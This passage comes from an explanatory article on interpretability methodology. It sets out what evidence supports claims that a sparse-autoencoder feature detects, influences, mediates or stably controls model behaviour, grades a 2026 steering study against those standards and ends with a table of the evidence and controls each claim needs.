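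Their survey of 186 published claims is less precise than their account of what evidence supports. Language models did most of the annotation, and their agreement about the strength of each claim was only moderate (0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The wording could exceed the evidence in 53.5% of claims, or 47.0% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" don't count. The share was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so the need to be brief doesn't explain it.

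The two papers also give different advice on reporting the result. Joshi and colleagues focus on stating exactly which quantity the experiment estimates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that when several explanations fit equally well, researchers should report all of them. For example, if five directions pass the joint test with similar effects, publishing only the one with the clearest label would be misleading.

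For the invented result, a careful statement might read: "On 200 pairs of English and French prompts, this feature's response alone produced 50% of the change in the logit difference, and 80% of the change disappeared without it." Someone else can check this statement, although it is less memorable than "the model's French feature".

### When control is enough

A researcher who only wants to steer a model doesn't need to establish mediation. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to be more polite. If adding a direction makes replies to customers' prompts more polite without making them less accurate, the direction is good enough, even if the chatbot doesn't use it to regulate politeness when nobody is steering it. Requiring proof of mediation could lead the company to reject the most effective direction, since the model may not normally use it.

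Joshi and colleagues discuss a broader version of this position, which they call pragmatic. Its supporters choose a measurable task where success would mean progress toward a real goal, and judge a method by its results on that task. Joshi and colleagues also accept that steering may need less exact knowledge of the model than other uses do. For example, finding the subspace that contains a group of related concepts may be enough to steer toward them, but editing one piece of knowledge requires separating it from the others.

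They object that success on one set of prompts doesn't explain when the method will fail on another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares the pragmatic aim but warns that a meaningless result can still score well on a benchmark that lacks a null model or an uncertainty estimate. Both are good reasons to test steering more thoroughly, but they don't justify requiring mediation. The company can test the direction on new prompts, compare it with random directions and with asking for politeness, and count how often it makes replies less polite.

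Conclusions about the unsteered model require more evidence than a steering result. Adding an "honesty" direction may make a model admit its mistakes, but that doesn't show that the model is honest whenever the feature is high. Using the feature as a monitor requires evidence of detection, including how often it misses dishonest answers. Claiming that the model will be honest because of the feature requires evidence of mediation in the situations that matter. Those situations may be rare or hard to reproduce, so evidence of control can easily seem more reassuring than it should.

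### Grading a published study

Jørgensen and Hansen's 2026 study is a good case for grading because they tested the same SAE features both on inputs (tagged Stack Exchange posts) and in steering.

The evidence for detection is good because people chose the tags for their own purposes, without seeing the features. A researcher could strengthen this evidence by adding near-miss texts. For example, a baseball feature should stay low on "the price is only a ballpark figure" and rise on a description of a game that never uses the word "baseball". The researcher also needs to measure a selected feature's matching score again on posts that were not used to select it.

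The evidence for influence is also good, mainly because the selected features steered better than random ones. This makes it unlikely that a strong enough intervention on just any feature would have worked.

Neither experiment tests whether the feature mediates the input's effect on the output. A joint test could change "cricket" to "baseball" in "In cricket, the player who delivers the ball is the", measure the change in the logit of "pitcher" minus the logit of "bowler", and then repeat the edit with the feature held at its value from the cricket prompt. If the change was almost as large with the feature held fixed, the feature would have little to do with this answer, even if it steered the model well. The researcher would then need to repeat the test on longer passages, because a topic feature may affect general word choice more than a single fact.

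The study provides only partial evidence of stability. It covers 11 forums and many topics, which suggests that the selection method works fairly widely. But each topic has its own feature, so this variety doesn't show that any one feature has a similar effect across contexts. Showing this would require results for one feature on different kinds of prompts, including the share of prompts on which steering has the opposite effect.

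The study mainly aimed to improve steering, so the lack of evidence for mediation limits how others should cite it but isn't a flaw in its design.

### The evidence that each claim needs

Each row adds to the evidence in the row above, except that showing influence doesn't require showing detection. The last column uses invented results to show how to word a conclusion without overstating the evidence.

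| Claim | Evidence needed | Controls | Suitable wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The feature's value rises on texts with the property and stays low on near-misses. The test includes ordinary passages that played no part in choosing the feature. | Repeat the search with shuffled labels or a randomized network. Use a second set of texts in which related properties vary independently. | "The feature was active on 94% of French passages and 2% of Spanish ones." |
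| Influence | Changing the feature changes the output at a stated strength, layer and position. | Make changes of the same size along random directions and along features with related meanings. Report each logit separately, and check fluency. | "Setting the feature to 6 raised the logit of 'oui' by 1.2." |
| Mediation | All four runs of the joint test, on many pairs of ordinary prompts. The report gives the total, direct and indirect effects, as well as both shares. | Patch the whole component, and compare the patched vectors with natural ones. For a learned direction, repeat the search with random weights in its layer. If the effect is small, look for backups. | "The feature's response was enough to produce 50% of the effect, and 80% disappeared without it." |
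| Stability | The joint test gives similar results in every kind of context that the claim covers, including new wording. Continued activation isn't enough, because the name features in GPT-2 kept firing on new sentences while their effects fell by half. | Report each kind of context separately, along with the share of prompts where the effect reverses. For a claim about the model, repeat the test with a second SAE. | "The indirect effect was between 1.2 and 1.7 in all six types of prompt, and it reversed on 3% of prompts." |
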